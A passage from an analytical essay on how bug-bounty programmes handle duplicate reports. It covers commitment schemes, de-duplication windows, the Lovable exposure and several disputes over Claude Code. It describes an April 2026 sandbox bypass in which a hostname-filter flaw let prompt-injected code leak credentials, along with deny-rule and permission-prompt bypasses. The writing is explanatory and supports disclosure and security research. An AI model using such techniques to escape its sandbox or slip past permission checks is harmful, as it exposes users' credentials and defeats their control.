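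If a vendor gives the bounty platform a list of known issues before a report arrives, the vendor cannot change the date later, as long as the platform keeps the original. The list is better evidence when its entries are specific. "Settings loader runs commands from untrusted projects" identifies one missing check, while "weaknesses in configuration handling" could match many unrelated reports. The researcher also has to trust the platform, which has the vendor as a customer.

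A public commit, a recorded change to code that anyone can download, is the only one of these that the researcher can examine without help. She can read the change to see whether it fixes the fault she found. She can also build the product from the code before and after the commit and test whether her attack stops working.

The date on a commit can be wrong, though, because Git, the system most programmers use to record changes, normally takes it from the programmer's computer, and the programmer can set it to anything. The time when a hosting service received the change, or when somebody else downloaded a copy, is more reliable. A commit also doesn't prove that the vendor knew it was repairing a security flaw, because programmers sometimes remove a flaw by accident while tidying up code. The Claude Code sandbox report of April 2026 also raises the question of what a commit proves.

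### Why vendors withhold evidence

Vendors have good reasons not to hand these records over. A ticket may contain source code, customers' names and links to related flaws. A penetration-test report usually covers many flaws, some of which may still be unfixed. OpenAI (2025) says in its policy on CVEs (the identifiers in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that keeping a flaw private can protect users until a fix or a sufficient mitigation is in place. It asks researchers to keep the details private until then, and commits to keeping their reports confidential too.

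This reason is weaker for the person who reported the flaw. She could do little harm with a ticket number and a date, although she might learn of a worse attack from a full record. The risk also falls after the vendor ships the fix, though some users won't update right away and the source code may still be secret. A vendor could reasonably give her the ticket's date when it closes her report and a fuller record after the fix.

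Preparing evidence also takes time. Google said in 2025 that it received around 200 reports a week. Writing an approved summary for even a tenth of those would mean about 20 a week, each needing an engineer who knows the flaw and perhaps a lawyer. Less creditably, a company may not want to give an outsider a dated ticket that shows how long it knew about a flaw while its users remained exposed.

A vendor that uses an outside bounty platform can show its evidence to the platform's staff without showing it to the researcher. Google doesn't have this option because it doesn't use an outside platform. Researchers often can't check the date of a finding in the public CVE catalogue either. For example, OpenAI's CVE policy covers flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes, and OpenAI generally doesn't reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers. A flaw that its staff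 found first may therefore never get a dated public entry.

### Committing to a ticket in advance

Cryptography can establish the date of a record without revealing the record. The method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) compares a hash to a human fingerprint, because it is easy to check whether two match and almost impossible to find two people with the same one.

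A vendor could use a hash function H, such as SHA-256, as follows.

1. On the day an engineer opens a ticket with the text t, the vendor generates a long random value r and joins it to the text.
2. The vendor computes the hash c = H(r, t) and publishes c. With SHA-256, c is 64 characters long, however long the ticket is.
3. If a researcher disputes a duplicate closure, the vendor gives her r and t. She computes the hash herself and compares it with the published c.

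In the invented history, the vendor would publish c on 16 March, when the engineer opens the ticket. A researcher reports the flaw on 1 April, and the vendor closes her report as an internal duplicate. She receives the ticket's text and the random value, runs a free program on them and gets c. This match shows that the text existed by 16 March, unless somebody has broken SHA-256.

The random value r keeps the ticket secret in the meantime, a property cryptographers call hiding. Without r, an attacker could guess the text, because tickets tend to be short and predictable. Combining 10,000 component names with 200 common kinds of flaw gives two million sentences, which a laptop can hash in a few seconds. An attacker who found a match would learn where to find an unrepaired flaw. If r consists of 256 random bits, the attacker would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ values, which is infeasible.

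The vendor also needs the hash to be binding, which means that the vendor cannot change the text after publishing the hash. To substitute a different ticket, it would have to find another pair of r and t with the same hash, and there is no publicly known way to do this for SHA-256. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* describes the same idea in a random draw. Each participant publishes the hash of a number before anybody reveals theirs, so nobody can change their number after seeing the others. Similarly, a vendor cannot change a ticket it has already hashed after reading a researcher's report.

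The hash contains no date, so the vendor has to publish it where any later change would be noticed, such as in a public log, or send it to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time. The vendor must do this before the outside report arrives. If a report arrives at 10 a.m. and the vendor publishes a batch of hashes at midnight that night, the batch could include the hash of a ticket that somebody wrote at 11 a.m. after reading the report.

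A vendor with a thousand tickets a day can publish a single hash that covers them all. It joins the ticket hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process with the results until one hash is left. To prove that a particular ticket was in the batch, the vendor reveals the ticket, its random value and the ten or so intermediate hashes that connect it to the published one. Publishing only one hash also avoids disclosing how many security tickets the vendor opens each day.

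However, the scheme proves only that a text existed by a certain date, so the scanner's unread alert would pass as easily as a ticket an engineer had spent a week on. The researcher and the vendor could still disagree about whether the ticket and the report describe bugs with the same root cause.

A dishonest vendor could also commit to a huge number of vague tickets and reveal only the one that fits a report. With 500 source files and 20 common mistakes, a script could quickly write 10,000 entries of the form "this file may lack this check", and a large share of incoming reports would each match one of them. A binding commitment prevents the vendor from rewriting an entry but still lets it choose which one to reveal. Publishing one combined hash a day makes the trick harder to spot, because outsiders can't see how many entries the hash covers.

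A platform could make this much harder by accepting an entry only if it includes a working proof of concept. In a dispute, the platform or the researcher could run the vendor's attack on the old version of the product, then check that the repair stops both that attack and the researcher's. An entry made up by a script would fail this test. The platform could also make the vendor open a random sample of old entries after repairing the flaws, then count how many were real. The vendor could publish a new hash when it confirms the flaw and another when it starts the repair, creating a dated history like the one in the table.

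The nearest published research applies commitments to flaws that the organiser of a bounty plants. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), the organiser publishes a commitment to the block of code with the planted flaw before the search starts, then opens the commitment afterwards to prove that it knew the flaw was there. Commitments suit planted flaws better than they suit tickets, because whoever plants a flaw understands it and the altered code shows the root cause, whereas a ticket may contain only a suspicion.

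No example has turned up so far of a live programme using hashes or trusted timestamps for its internal tickets, though one may exist. Immunefi's private self-reports are the closest working arrangement. The platform receives the text itself, so its staff could reject a vague entry on the day it arrives, which nobody can do with a hash. But the vendor has to tell another company about a flaw it hasn't fixed yet. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* discusses the same choice for planted flaws, calling the platform the natural candidate for a trusted party and offering the commitment as a way to do without one.

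## The Claude Code sandbox report of April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic closed a report of a sandbox flaw in Claude Code as an internal duplicate. A public commit shows that Anthropic had fixed the flaw before it received the report. Aonan Guan, who sent the report and leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, does not dispute the dates, but he complains that Anthropic never told users about the flaw.

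Claude Code's network sandbox uses a filter to block the assistant's commands from connecting to any site the user hasn't approved. Anthropic built the sandbox to stop a model compromised by prompt injection from leaking private files or downloading malware. The filter checked the end of a hostname (a server's name), but the operating system stopped reading the name at a special character. An attacker could therefore put that character in a name that ended like an approved site but led to the attacker's own server.

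The attack worked only if the user had approved a group of addresses with a wildcard. The attacker also had to run code inside the sandbox, for example through a prompt injection. Lyons (2026) reported in the Register article *Even Claude agrees* that such an attacker could steal anything the sandbox could access, including cloud credentials and GitHub tokens.

The timeline below combines Guan's post of 20 May with the accounts in The Register and in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.

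| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Anthropic releases the sandbox with the flaw in it |
| 27 March 2026 | Anthropic commits a repair to the public code of sandbox-runtime, the library behind the sandbox |
| 31 March | Anthropic ships the repair in Claude Code 2.1.88, by its own account |
| 1 April | Anthropic releases version 2.1.90, the first that Guan counts as repaired |
| 3 April | Guan reports the flaw through HackerOne |
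| 4 April | Anthropic closes the report as a duplicate of an internal report |
| 7 April | Anthropic replies to Guan about a CVE for the flaw |
| 20 May | Guan publishes his findings, still without a CVE or an advisory from Anthropic |

### Who was first

Going by the commit, Anthropic was a week ahead of Guan. The commit's date alone would not settle the matter, but the release history also supports this. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026) lists when new versions of Claude Code appeared on npm, a public registry of software packages. Version 2.1.88 appeared on 30 March at 22:36 UTC, less than an hour and a half before the date Anthropic gives. Version 2.1.89 followed about a day later, and 2.1.90 on 1 April at 23:31 UTC.

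Anthropic and Guan disagree about which of these versions first contained the repair, possibly because of an unrelated accident with 2.1.88. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic had included a file in that version that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code, more than 512,000 lines, and promptly withdrew the package. By 5 April, nobody could download 2.1.88 from its usual address on npm, so a researcher comparing versions after the withdrawal would have had trouble testing it. This doesn't explain why Guan names 2.1.90 rather than 2.1.89, which was still available. He may not have tested 2.1.89, or it may have lacked the repair.

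Either way, Anthropic fixed the flaw before Guan reported it. If Guan is right about the version, the repaired program was on npm by the end of 1 April, and he sent his report on 3 April. This follows from Guan's version number and npm's timestamp, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's account. The disagreement matters more to users who want to know when they stopped being exposed, and for them the difference is about two days.

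### Whether Anthropic was right to close the report

The commit and the releases show that a fix existed before Guan's report, but not when Anthropic found the flaw or whether the fix was deliberate. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had identified and fixed the issue before the report arrived. A spokesperson told Lyons that Anthropic had closed the report as "a duplicate of an internal finding". The statements in the two articles give no discovery date and mention no internal ticket.

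There is no evidence that somebody removed the flaw by accident and Anthropic called it a finding afterwards, and it would hardly change the outcome if that had happened. By 3 April the current version of Claude Code no longer had the flaw, so the report gave Anthropic nothing to repair. Guan would probably have received nothing even under Microsoft's and Bugcrowd's more generous rules. The two findings also appear to concern the same flaw, since Guan accepts that a version released before his report stops his attack.

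The vendor also had little reason to withhold its evidence in this case. The fix had shipped and the commit was already public, so linking to it would have revealed nothing new and would have let Guan check the closure in a few minutes.

The closure probably cost Guan no money. According to SecurityWeek, he reported through Anthropic's bug bounty programme on HackerOne, but Guan says he used the VDP, which was also on HackerOne. Under the VDP policy of 23 February, which was still in force on 3 April, Anthropic (2026) offered no rewards, had no rule on duplicates and forbade researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure. When Anthropic stopped accepting new VDP reports on 7 May, it said it would continue to triage existing ones as before, so the change gave Guan no new claim to a bounty.

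Anthropic paid for some reports before it had a public bounty policy. The earliest public version of that policy dates from 7 May, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes a $100 payment for an earlier, separate flaw that Guan had found in Claude Code Security Review, a tool that runs on GitHub. Anthropic might therefore have chosen to pay him for a new flaw in April, though it had not publicly promised to. Under the May policy, it pays only for the first report of a flaw.

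### The earlier flaw, CVE-2025-66479

Guan's complaint about public notice goes back to another vulnerability in the same sandbox. If a user set the sandbox to block all outbound connections, it allowed all of them. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16 of the sandbox-runtime library and updated Claude Code on 26 November 2025.

Lyons credits Guan with finding and reporting both flaws, while SecurityWeek attributes the earlier one to a different researcher. GitHub's advisory on that earlier flaw, *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025), thanks a GitHub user called bendrucker for the report and does not mention Guan. The CVE record lists how the flaw was discovered as "unknown". GitHub reserved the CVE number on 2 December and published the record two days later.

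Guan's chronology reconciles the accounts. Guan says that bendrucker raised the problem on GitHub on 18 November, and that he himself found it independently and reported it through HackerOne on 21 November. If so, Lyons is right that Guan found and reported the flaw, and SecurityWeek is right that someone else raised it first. Both were outsiders, and Anthropic publicly credited bendrucker, the earlier of the two.

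The CVE covers sandbox-runtime, not Claude Code. Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, but according to Lyons, Anthropic refused, saying, "The root cause is in the library." Vendors use the same logic to merge duplicates, giving each fault one entry however many products contain it. This keeps the catalogue tidy, but users check it to find out whether the product they run is affected. Guan objected that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library.

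Security software may not have shown them the connection either. Companies often check for vulnerable libraries by comparing their lists of installed packages with the CVE catalogue. Claude Code comes from npm largely as one bundled file, about 13.2 MB in the version that *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* examined. If sandbox-runtime is inside that file, a tool that only reads package lists would probably miss it. GitHub also rates the flaw as low severity, so even a company that got an alert might have given it low priority.

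### Whether Anthropic should have told users

Guan told Lyons that a sandbox with a hole is worse than no sandbox, because a user without one at least knows that nothing restricts the assistant. He thinks vendors can reasonably differ over whether to issue CVEs, "but the advisory is a must". He also showed the flaw to Claude, which agreed that it was a real bypass. Anthropic had not denied this.

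The practical argument for an advisory is that an update cannot undo a leak. If an attacker copied a password in February, they still have it after the user installs the April version. Guan advises anyone who used a wildcard list on a machine with credentials to treat the whole period, about five and a half months, as a possible leak. Those users would want to replace their credentials and check old connection logs, but they have no reason to do either unless someone tells them about the flaw.

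Anthropic publicly answered that the fix is in a commit that "Anyone can view". The commit is good evidence of who was first, but a poor way to warn users, because hardly any of them will read the commits of a library they don't know they have. Attackers have a reason to read them, since a security fix shows where the old version is weak. This one was public for three or four days before Anthropic released 2.1.88.

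There is a better case for staying quiet, though Anthropic does not make it in either article. Claude Code normally updates itself, so many users would have received the fix without doing anything. The attack also required a particular setting and code already running in the sandbox. Anthropic had introduced the sandbox runtime as a beta, which some users would take as a warning. If Anthropic had no sign of an attack, it may have judged that an advisory would mostly alarm people who had never been at risk. But Anthropic could have said in the advisory that only wildcard users were affected, so everyone else could ignore it.

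Anthropic's original release notes for 2.1.88 listed about 40 changes, down to voice mode on Windows and the display of Devanagari text, but no sandbox or security repair. After the withdrawal, Anthropic left that version out of its changelog, which goes from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89. The entries for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 don't mention the hostname repair either.

Anthropic did disclose other security fixes. In the changelog entry for version 2.1.90, it listed fixes for several ways around the permission checks on its PowerShell tool, which runs Windows commands. On 9 April it reported fixing a bypass that could lead to "arbitrary code execution", and the next day it reported fixing a command injection vulnerability.

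Anthropic had also published advisories on other holes in Claude Code's sandbox. GitHub's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) dates from 6 February and includes thanks to an outside researcher. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes another escape, in which Claude Code could write files outside the project folder. This escape became public on 21 April, between Guan's report and his post.

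The closest comparison is probably the flaw described in GitHub's *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* (2026), from 3 February. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages did not properly check whether an address belonged to a trusted site, so it could contact an attacker's server without the user's approval. In the April flaw, the sandbox also treated an attacker's server as an approved one. The February flaw received a CVE for Claude Code itself and a severity score of 7.1 out of 10 (high).

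Anthropic may have treated the flaws differently because of who found them. Outsiders reported the sandbox escape of 6 February and the flaw of November 2025, whereas Anthropic attributes the April finding to its own security team. Anthropic may have an unwritten rule like OpenAI's, which limits CVEs to flaws found outside its standard internal processes. This is a guess based on a handful of advisories. If it is right, whether users hear about a sandbox flaw depends on who found it, even though the flaw exposes them to the same attack either way.

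No later advisory for the April flaw has turned up. In mid-July 2026, GitLab's advisory database still had only one entry for the library, *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, which covers the November flaw.

Anthropic changed its written promises to researchers when it moved them to the public bounty on 7 May, about two weeks before Guan published. Under the VDP, Anthropic had promised to work with researchers "to support timely and safe disclosure" of their findings. The bounty policy doesn't include that sentence, though in it Anthropic still supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to agree the timing with it. Neither policy commits Anthropic to publishing an advisory, whether a researcher or its own staff first found the flaw.

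## Known but unfixed flaws, and how long they can block new reports

Anthropic had already repaired the Claude Code sandbox flaw by the time Guan reported it. Closing a report as a duplicate is harder to defend while the flaw is still open. A vendor that records a flaw in January and hasn't repaired it by June can close every report that arrives in between as a duplicate. Yet each of those reports shows that an outsider can still find the flaw, so an attacker probably could too. Partly for this reason, Microsoft pays for the first outside report of a flaw it already knows about, but it pays nothing for later ones. A vendor that owes nothing for later reports also has less reason to repair the flaw quickly.

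### Time limits on duplicates

A de-duplication window limits how long an earlier record can make later reports duplicates. HackerOne recommends one only in the Competitive tier of its framework. At the Baseline tier, a vendor only has to explain how it treats duplicates of long-open flaws and acknowledge that long exposure is a continuing risk. HackerOne's sample wording for that tier lets the vendor keep closing reports as duplicates no matter how much time has passed, with case-by-case exceptions.

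In the Competitive tier, HackerOne suggests that a known flaw should stop blocking new reports after 90 days if it is critical, 180 days if it is high-severity and 365 days otherwise. After that, the vendor pays the full bounty if a new report shows a clear, high impact, and part of the bounty, such as half, if the impact is less certain.

Suppose Ana reports a high-severity flaw in the invented coding assistant on 12 January 2026. The vendor normally pays $10,000 for such a flaw, and this one turns out to be hard to fix.

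| Date | Day | What happens | What the vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 0 | Ana reports the flaw | $10,000 |
| 20 March | 67 | Ben reports the same flaw | Nothing |
| 10 June | 149 | Carla reports it | Nothing |
| 11 July | 180 | The window ends | |
| 15 July | 184 | Dan reports it | $10,000, or $5,000 at half rate |
| 1 August | 201 | The vendor ships a repair | |
| 20 September | 251 | An update has brought the flaw back, and Ella reports it | $10,000 |

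Ella is paid because HackerOne's sample policy restarts the window when a repaired flaw returns. Carla has more reason to complain, because she warned the vendor five weeks before Dan did, but he gets the money. HackerOne doesn't say whether she may send her report again on 11 July.

The result also depends on the severity the vendor assigns. If the flaw were critical, the window would have ended on 12 April and Carla would have been paid instead of Dan. If it were medium, the window would run until 12 January 2027 and Dan would not be paid either. HackerOne lets vendors choose their own limits. Its sample policy, which is more generous to researchers than its suggested thresholds, sets the window at 90 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 180 days for the rest, so Carla would be paid under that policy too.

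HackerOne separately suggests maximum repair times of 90 days for critical flaws, 120 for high and 180 for medium and low. The repair is due on the day the window ends for a critical flaw, 60 days before it ends for a high-severity flaw and 185 days before for a medium one. Between those two dates, a vendor that hasn't fixed the flaw is late by HackerOne's standard but still owes later reporters nothing. Carla's report fell into this gap because it came after the repair was due on 12 May.

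It's also unclear how vendors should treat reports that come after Dan's. HackerOne says vendors can treat his report as a new finding, which suggests that it starts its own window and that a report of the same flaw on 16 July would be a duplicate of his. Otherwise the vendor would owe a bounty to everyone who reported the flaw between 11 July and the repair.

HackerOne's wording leaves a larger gap for internal duplicates. The window limits how long a report can be a duplicate of "previous submissions", and a ticket in the vendor's own tracker may not count as one. If a vendor did apply the window to its tickets, a ticket from August 2025 would be good evidence that the vendor knew about the flaw before Ben did, and equally good evidence that it had left the flaw open for seven months.

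The main argument against windows is that some repairs take a long time for good reasons. The vendor may have to rebuild a large part of the product or wait for a supplier, and HackerOne allows exceptions to its repair limits in both cases. Paying Dan in such cases doesn't speed up the repair. But Dan had no way to know that the vendor already had the flaw on file, and the vendor could have told him.

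### Publishing known issues

A vendor can warn researchers about known flaws by publishing a list of them. HackerOne suggests that vendors put flaws they can't repair promptly on their security page as "known legacy findings". If Ben had seen such an entry in March, he could have worked on something else. The list also settles most arguments about who was first, as long as someone has kept a dated copy of the page that shows when the entry appeared.

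The list is hard to word because attackers can read it too. A precise entry would save both Ben and a criminal a week of work. A vague one reveals little, but it might discourage researchers from reporting a different and worse flaw in the same part of the product. Public lists therefore suit flaws that do little damage or that everybody already knows about. For a critical flaw, a private filing with the platform, as in Immunefi's programme, makes more sense.

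A list also reduces the pressure on the vendor to fix flaws quickly. HackerOne sets no limit on how long a flaw can stay on the list, and doesn't say whether listing a flaw stops the window from expiring. If it does, a vendor could list every flaw it is slow to fix and never pay for a second report of the same flaw.

When a vendor rejects a report because it concerns an out-of-scope website, HackerOne wants the vendor to add that site to the guidelines if it wasn't already listed. A vendor could likewise list a known flaw after the first duplicate report, so that the next researcher doesn't waste her time. Anthropic already pays a discretionary $100 for similar help, when a report leads it to document a security risk.

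### The Lovable case

A list of known or accepted behaviour can do harm when the vendor forgets to update it. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds apps and websites from a conversation with an AI, had given HackerOne's analysts guidance on what counted as intended behaviour. The guidance was out of date, so the analysts turned away reports of a real flaw for about two months.

The fullest account is Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). Originally, making a Lovable project "public" let anyone see its source code and the whole conversation with the AI. Many users thought "public" meant only that people could visit the finished website. During 2025, Lovable removed outside access to the chats and code, and by November it had made all new projects private by default. In February 2026, a change to its servers accidentally restored that access. From 3 February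 to 20 April, any Lovable user with the link to a public project could potentially read its chats and source code. Lovable says that private projects were never affected.

Lovable says a researcher first reported the flaw on 22 February and that several more reports followed. HackerOne's analysts closed all of them without passing them to Lovable's security team, because Lovable's guidance still described public chats as intended behaviour. On 20 April, 57 days after the first report, a researcher published the flaw, and Lovable says it shipped a fix within two hours.

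The exposure mattered because developers may paste passwords and API keys (codes that give a program access to another service) into the chat, The Stack explains. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* adds that one project's source code contained database credentials, which led to the names, job titles and LinkedIn profiles of real people at a Danish non-profit.

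The researcher, who posts on X as @weezerOSINT, tells a different story from Lovable on several points.

| Point | Lovable | The researcher, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 22 February | 3 March |
| What happened to it | Analysts closed it without escalating it | Lovable marked it as triaged |
| Repairs before 20 April | None mentioned | Lovable protected new projects but not old ones |
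| Duplicate closure | None mentioned | Lovable marked a report as a duplicate and left the flaw open |

The researcher may not have known about the earlier report, which would explain why the two accounts give different dates for the first one. Lovable had no reason to invent a date that made it look slower. The disagreement about triage is more serious, because the "Triaged" status marks an accepted report, which is hard to reconcile with Lovable's statement that analysts closed every report without escalating it. An analyst may have accepted the March report and then closed it after reading the guidance, but nobody has published the report's history.

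The researcher's evidence for a partial repair came from a test. Using the same free account, they requested two projects by the same developer. Lovable's server denied access to the one created in April 2026 but returned the older one with all its source code. This fits a repair that covered only new projects, but it also fits Lovable's account, in which new projects had been private by default since November 2025 and the flaw affected only public ones. The Next Web says that the affected projects dated from before November 2025, as one would expect if the default setting made the difference. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher would have needed to test a new project that its owner had made public.

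Press accounts also differ on which report was marked as a duplicate. The Next Web says it was the researcher's follow-up. The Stack says researchers who tried to report the flaw again a few days before publication had the same experience. But *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) quotes the researcher as writing, "The bug was reported 48 days ago", and then that Lovable "marked it as duplicate", which sounds like the original report from March. Dharampal-Hornby also dates the post on X a day earlier than Lovable does, and says Lovable took several hours to respond. Lovable may be counting its two hours from when its staff understood the problem.

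If the follow-up was the duplicate, the case shows how closing a report as a duplicate repeats any mistake made about the original. An analyst reads the first report, checks the guidance and concludes that the behaviour is intended. When the second report arrives, the analyst only has to decide whether it describes the same behaviour as the first. It does, so the analyst correctly closes it as a duplicate, and nobody rechecks the first decision. Matching software would have made the same mistake faster, since it compares reports with each other and not with the product.

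A de-duplication window would not have helped here. Fifty-seven days is shorter than even the window for critical flaws. A window also measures how long a vendor has left an accepted flaw unfixed, and Lovable says its security team had never heard of this one.

The repeated reports could have helped, though. When several people independently report behaviour that the vendor calls intended, either the vendor has explained its product badly or its guidance is wrong, and both were true of Lovable. An easy safeguard would be to send the original report back to the vendor's own staff the first time somebody reports the same behaviour again.

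Lovable probably would not have paid for the closed reports. The Stack and The Next Web both call its programme a bug bounty, but *Lovable VDP*, an entry in a public directory of such programmes, lists recognition as the only reward. The closures harmed users most, because their chats stayed readable in the meantime.

Lovable first replied on X that it "did not suffer a data breach" and that its documentation had been unclear. It then said its partners at HackerOne had closed the reports because they thought the behaviour was intended. Two days later, it accepted that the analysts had been following documents Lovable had supplied. It promised to retrain the analysts, reassess all the reports it had received, and update the guidance automatically whenever a product change affects access to users' data. The automatic updates address the cause most directly, because Lovable had changed its product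 in 2025 without updating the guidance.

### Anthropic's notice on permission bypasses

Lovable's analysts relied on an outdated description of the product. In May 2026, Anthropic warned researchers that it would probably close reports of new permission-prompt bypasses as duplicates, on the basis of a repair it had planned but not yet made. Its bounty policy called this repair a "more holistic fix".

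There is a good engineering case for this, because a user can write the same shell command in many ways, and a check that recognises one may miss another. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists repeated fixes of this kind in April. On 8 April, Anthropic tightened its checks on commands for Bash, a common command-line shell. The next day it fixed several more ways of running Bash commands without the proper prompt. On 17 April it fixed rules that missed a forbidden command when another program launched it, and stopped automatically approving certain uses of a file-search command that can delete files. Repairing the general weakness once should be better for users than another year of separate fixes, and may also stop bypasses that nobody has reported.

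The notice also gave researchers fair warning, so they could decide not to spend a week on permission bypasses. Ben and Carla, in the example above, didn't have that choice. Anthropic already pays a single bounty for several flaws with one underlying cause, so the notice arguably only applied that rule to a case that was bound to come up.

The earlier "record" in this case is a planned redesign. Anthropic could close a report as a duplicate because its engineers expected the redesign to stop the attack, even if none of its employees had ever thought of that bypass. The same-fix test always involves some prediction, but the effect of a small repair due next week is easier to predict than that of a redesign with no announced date. Anthropic also didn't say which bypasses the redesign would cover, so researchers couldn't work out in advance whether theirs would count.

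New reports would still be useful to Anthropic, since it could test the redesign against every new bypass, but it would probably not pay for most of them. HackerOne advises paying a bonus for a duplicate that leads to an additional fix, which would apply if a report exposed a gap in the planned design. Anthropic's written rule, however, is to reward only the first report.

Anthropic sets no time limit on such closures, although it uses time limits elsewhere in the policy. For instance, it excludes widely publicised flaws from rewards until a patch has been available for 30 days. It could similarly have set a deadline for its own project and resumed paying for bypasses if the fix wasn't ready by then.

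A simpler solution would be to leave the reports open. When the general fix ships, an engineer would run each reported attack against the new version. If the attack fails, the report was a duplicate, as predicted. If it still works, the researcher gets a bounty and her report keeps its original date. Under HackerOne's ordinary rule, an attack that still works after a fix is finished already counts as a new flaw, but a researcher whose report Anthropic closed in May would have to notice that the fix had shipped, retest her attack and send a new report before anybody else did.

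The notice was still in the policy on 13 June 2026. There is no known later announcement that Anthropic has finished the project or withdrawn the notice, so a researcher with a new bypass should check the current policy before reporting it.

Anthropic kept working on the problem. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese technology company that summarises Claude Code's releases, lists many changes to the permission checks in version 2.1.214, from July. One made certain Bash checks "fail closed", which generally means that the program withholds approval when it can't determine whether a command is safe. Anthropic says in its August documentation that, in manual mode, a command needs the user's approval unless it matches an existing rule, and that suspicious Bash commands need approval even if the user has approved them before. These measures may be parts of the general fix or more repairs for individual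 bypasses. If they are individual repairs, Anthropic's prediction that one fix would cover the bypasses looks weaker.

### Adversa's claim about an unused parser

An earlier dispute concerned a fix that, according to the security company Adversa AI, Anthropic had written but not released to users. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026), published on 2 April, is based on source code that Anthropic accidentally exposed a few days before. Users can set deny rules to forbid Claude Code from running particular commands. Adversa found that for some complicated commands, Claude Code did not apply these rules and only asked the user whether to proceed.

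Adversa also claims that the source contained two parsers, which break a command into parts so that Claude Code can check each one. The older parser was in every public version and had the flaw. The newer one checked the deny rules first, but Anthropic had not switched it on in public versions. Adversa concluded, "The fix was already written."

The claim about the two parsers is specific enough to take seriously, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic knew about the flaw. Adversa quotes a comment in the older code that calls asking the user a "safe default", so whoever wrote it presumably thought the behaviour was acceptable. The newer parser could have removed the flaw by accident, as a commit can. The internal ticket that Adversa also cites is about slow performance. If Anthropic had closed an outsider's report of the flaw as an internal duplicate, neither the ticket nor the newer parser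 would have been good evidence that Anthropic had recognised the security problem.

Anthropic may also have had reasons to hold back the newer parser, which might have been slow or blocked too many harmless commands. Adversa says the parser was tested, but source code is weak evidence of how well it worked for real users.

Two days after publishing, Adversa AI added that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90, citing a phrase in the release notes about deny rules degrading when parsing fails. The full line, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, is about the PowerShell tool, whereas Adversa's finding was about Bash. Anthropic may also have fixed the Bash flaw in that version without mentioning it, but the release note is not evidence that it did. On 9 April, Anthropic reported fixing another case in which Claude Code asked the user about a command that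 a Bash deny rule should have blocked. The result was the same as in Adversa's finding, but Anthropic described different commands.

No direct reply from Anthropic to Adversa has turned up. One developer has written that Anthropic's security team described deny rules as a convenience, not a barrier against deliberately hostile commands, though it's unclear whether the team was discussing Adversa's finding. On that view, a report like Adversa's would be "informative", not a duplicate, because there would be no vulnerability to duplicate. But Anthropic labelled a Bash deny-rule fix "Security" in its changelog of 17 April, so at least some of its staff seem to treat failures of these rules as security problems.

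Anthropic's general fix, announced in May, may have included the newer parser, but this is a guess. Any vendor's de-duplication window should keep running while a repair is unused, because users remain exposed until the vendor ships the repair and switches it on.

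## What the second finder receives

A researcher who reports a flaw that is already on record usually gets no money for it, however good the report. Some vendors make exceptions, and the hacking contest Pwn2Own regularly pays people for bugs that the vendor or another contestant already knew about.

### Paying only the first report

Anthropic has one of the strictest rules. In its bounty policy of 7 May 2026, it tells researchers that when duplicates occur, "we only award the first report that was received", as long as its staff can fully reproduce the flaw. Suppose Ana reports a flaw on Monday but leaves out a step, and Ben sends complete instructions on Tuesday. Ben should get the bounty. But if Ana supplies the missing step on Wednesday, she could argue that her report still arrived first. Anthropic doesn't say which date counts.

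The rule is quick to apply because the platform's timestamps settle the order, and it saves the vendor money because each flaw is paid for once. It is harsh on near ties, though. If Ana's report arrives at 10:00 and Ben's at 10:20, Ana might get $10,000 and Ben nothing, although neither could have copied the other. A vendor could give them $5,000 each, but Anthropic makes no exception for near ties. HackerOne asks vendors to switch on a feature that lets researchers submit findings jointly, but it only helps people who know about each other beforehand.

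Anthropic applies the policy that was in force when a flaw was reported, so a stricter duplicate rule adopted later could not cancel a bounty for an earlier report.

### Whether an internal finding is a "report"

It isn't clear that Anthropic's wording covers flaws its own staff found. In ordinary English, a company receives a report from somebody else, and an engineer who opens a ticket has not sent one. On that reading, the first outsider to report an internally known flaw has sent "the first report that was received" and should get the bounty. One could make the same argument about OpenAI's 2024 promise to credit the first person to report a unique vulnerability. Salesforce and Dune avoid the problem by explicitly mentioning internal findings.

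Anthropic could reply that "only" rules out paying for second reports without guaranteeing payment for every first one. It also runs its programme on HackerOne, whose definition of a duplicate includes flaws the vendor's team already knew about. Anthropic previously closed Guan's April report as a duplicate of an internal finding, though that report came under the unpaid VDP.

The notice about permission-prompt bypasses is harder to interpret. It covered bypasses that nobody at Anthropic had seen yet, so Anthropic would have needed it whether or not internal knowledge made a report a duplicate. If internal knowledge did, the notice was arguably unnecessary only for bypasses Anthropic already knew about.

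Anthropic probably means to exclude flaws it has already found internally, but a researcher could fairly complain that it never said so. Even if internal findings count as earlier reports, the condition about reproducing the flaw might help her. If Anthropic held its own records to that standard, an unread scanner alert could not block her report, because nobody could reproduce an attack from it.

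### Bonuses, reduced awards and grace periods

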